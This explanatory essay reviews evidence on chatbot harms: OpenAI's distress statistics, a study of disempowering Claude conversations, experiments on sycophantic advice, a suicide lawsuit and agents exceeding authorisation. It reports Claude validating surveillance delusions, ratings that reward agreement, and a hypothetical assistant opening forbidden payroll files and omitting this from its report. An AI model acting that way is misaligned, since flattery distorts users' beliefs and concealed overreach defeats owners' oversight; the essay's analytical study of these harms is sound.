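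In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts them into numbers of people, on the assumption of about 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
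|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those would be false alarms.

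The weekly rate also doesn't show how many users are affected over a year. The share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show these signs every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week. The table also describes the condition of users rather than harm by ChatGPT, since people were suicidal before chatbots existed and some suicidal people now use them.

OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fall short of the company's guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction in undesired answers, of 39% to 52%. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, roughly as often as the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. These reductions don't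 show how much harm remains, because a 65% reduction could leave a failure rate of 3.5% or 14%, depending on whether the rate started at 10% or 40%.

OpenAI built a test of long conversations from realistic cases that models were likely to fail, and it estimates that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. It has also tried adding "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time because the signs are scattered across otherwise ordinary messages. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did not make ordinary answers noticeably worse, but also that a reward model trained on everyday preferences would not have learned to favour them.

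### A week of conversations with Claude

OpenAI's rates cover acute distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The last two criteria compare what a person does with what that person would want, the same comparison that defines a misprediction.

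A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over moral judgement altogether. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

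The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had actually happened. In 0.048%, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values.

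These averages combine subjects with very different rates. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so a developer who watched only the overall rate could easily miss a problem in conversations about relationships.

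Claude agreed too readily in these conversations far more often than it invented false information, which it rarely did. In one group of conversations, users suspected that someone was watching them, and over 30 to 50 or more exchanges Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then built on each confirmation. Most conversations in which beliefs could become distorted escalated this way, which largely fits Yao's account of a self-reinforcing loop.

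When users asked Claude to judge the people in their lict or to tell them what to do, most conversations stayed at about the same level rather than escalating, with users asking the same kind of question again and again. A developer who looked only for conversations that get worse would miss these, even though a person who lets Claude write every message to their partner may be giving up more than one who gradually talks himself into a strange theory.

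Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted said they regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me". They had read the drafts and chosen to send them, so a system predicting their approval would have been right when they sent the messages but wrong soon afterwards.

The true rates of harm could be higher than the measured ones, because Sharma and colleagues studied conversations one at a time, and someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so. Errors by the rating model could also make the measured rates too high or too low. The results may not hold for other companies' chatbots, which behave differently and have different users.

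### High ratings for harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

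A thumbs-down records only harm that the user has recognised. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped uncover it and will rate the chatbot well. Training on such ratings would reward a model for convincing users of false claims. Williams and colleagues produced this result with simulated users, and the Claude data suggest that real users' ratings create a similar incentive. The evidence is limited because few users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

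The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise continued gradually for months. Sharma and colleagues think users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. They could not separate these explanations. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't account for the whole increase.

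They then tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Giving the reward model more answers to choose from did not substantially change the share of its picks that were disempowering. If it had fully represented people's interest in making up their own minds, that share should have fallen.

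This looks like partial coverage in a realistic reward model. Although the raw ratings appeared to favour disempowering answers, the reward model neither favoured them nor did much to discourage them. However, picking the best of 32 answers is mild optimisation, and full training might sacrifice the value that the reward model leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict.

### Experiments on agreeable advice

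Records of real use can't show whether an agreeable chatbot changes people or merely attracts those who already think a certain way. Researchers can find out through experiments, by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what a user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

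The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either validated what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot validated them were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

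In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. A warm tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Telling people that an AI system had written the reply made them trust it less, but it swayed them just as much. Labelling replies as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from this effect.

All three experiments compared agreement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the agreeable chatbot inflating people's opinion of themselves and how much came from the disapproving one making them think again.

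Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. But some of the effect they measured may well have come from the disapproving chatbot.

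The same researchers ran one of the few experiments long enough to show drift in real people. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day or were in a control group that used no chatbot. Participants who used the agreeable version ended up almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people.

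That is a small difference, and not all of it was gradual. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted. But people's sense that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the agreeable version. The software erased the history after every conversation, so the chatbot had not learned anything more about them. The change must have been in the users, and weekly tests of the chatbot alone would not have detected it.

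When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. A company that set its default by majority vote would therefore give the agreeable chatbot to the many users who preferred another.

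Agreement can also mislead people about facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. An owner who treats her assistant's automatic agreement as evidence that she is right makes the same mistake as the assistant that took her silence for approval.

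Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on immediate satisfaction overlooks slow effects of this kind. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. If the same happened to the owner, she would get worse at spotting her assistant's mistakes the longer she relied on it. They also cite evidence of lasting benefits, including less loneliness among AI companion users who already have a moderate social life. A developer would therefore have to measure more than low ratings for satisfaction with friends.

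### What a single case can establish

Average results don't show the worst outcomes. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* describes a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT at length. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. After his death, OpenAI published a statement about safeguards in long conversations, in which it promised parental controls and easier access to emergency services. It also said it was considering ways for users to name a trusted contact.

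The number of mentions of suicide is hard to interpret because it includes both replies that urge someone to call a hotline and replies that encourage suicide. Only the text of the conversations can distinguish the two. A full and authentic transcript that contains harmful replies proves that the safeguards failed in that conversation, which is enough to refute a claim that such a failure can't happen. The transcript may also show whether the safeguards failed suddenly or gradually.

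Establishing that the chatbot caused a death is harder, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. Distress may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer, so a long conversation before a crisis could be a symptom as well as a cause. And when more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, some will die whatever effect the chatbot has. Even a chatbot that saved lives on balance would appear in the records of some users who died, and court files would rarely include the people it had helped.

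The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. The court will have to consider what caused each person's injury, but a developer who wants to know whether one version of a chatbot is safer than another has to compare large groups of users.

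Such a comparison needs a great many people. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a new version of the model raises that by a tenth, to 0.165%. By the usual rule of thumb, a randomised test needs about

$$\frac{16 \times 0.0015}{0.00015^2} \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At ChatGPT's scale, an increase of that size would mean about 120,000 more people a week. An A/B test on a small number of users, like the one that approved the GPT-4o update, would almost certainly miss it.

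### Agents that go beyond what their user authorised

An agent can do damage directly, whereas bad advice has to be followed first. OpenAI describes an internal model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company gave a limited group access, monitored the model and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. It then restored access and kept monitoring.

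As with GPT-4o, testing missed a problem that later appeared in use. This time OpenAI found it during limited use inside the company, before hundreds of millions of people had the model. OpenAI concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, so developers need to be able to step in or withdraw a system after release. For an agent, that works only if someone steps in before it does something that restoring an older model can't undo, such as deleting a file.

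An agent that oversteps may have mispredicted what its user would permit or ignored a correct prediction. One way to tell is to vary how clearly the user states the limit. For example, a business owner might ask her assistant to reconcile the year's accounts without mentioning the payroll records, and it might open them in 30 of 100 trials. If she adds "do not open payroll" and the number falls to 1, the assistant had probably misjudged or never considered what she wanted, and clearer instructions would prevent most of the trouble. If the number falls only to 28, telling the assistant what she wants has almost no effect on what it does.

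The assistant's later report is further evidence. If it wrongly thought it had permission, it would probably list the payroll records among its sources, and the owner could correct it. If it leaves them out only in the trials where she had forbidden it to open them, it has probably predicted her objection correctly and used that prediction to keep her from finding out.
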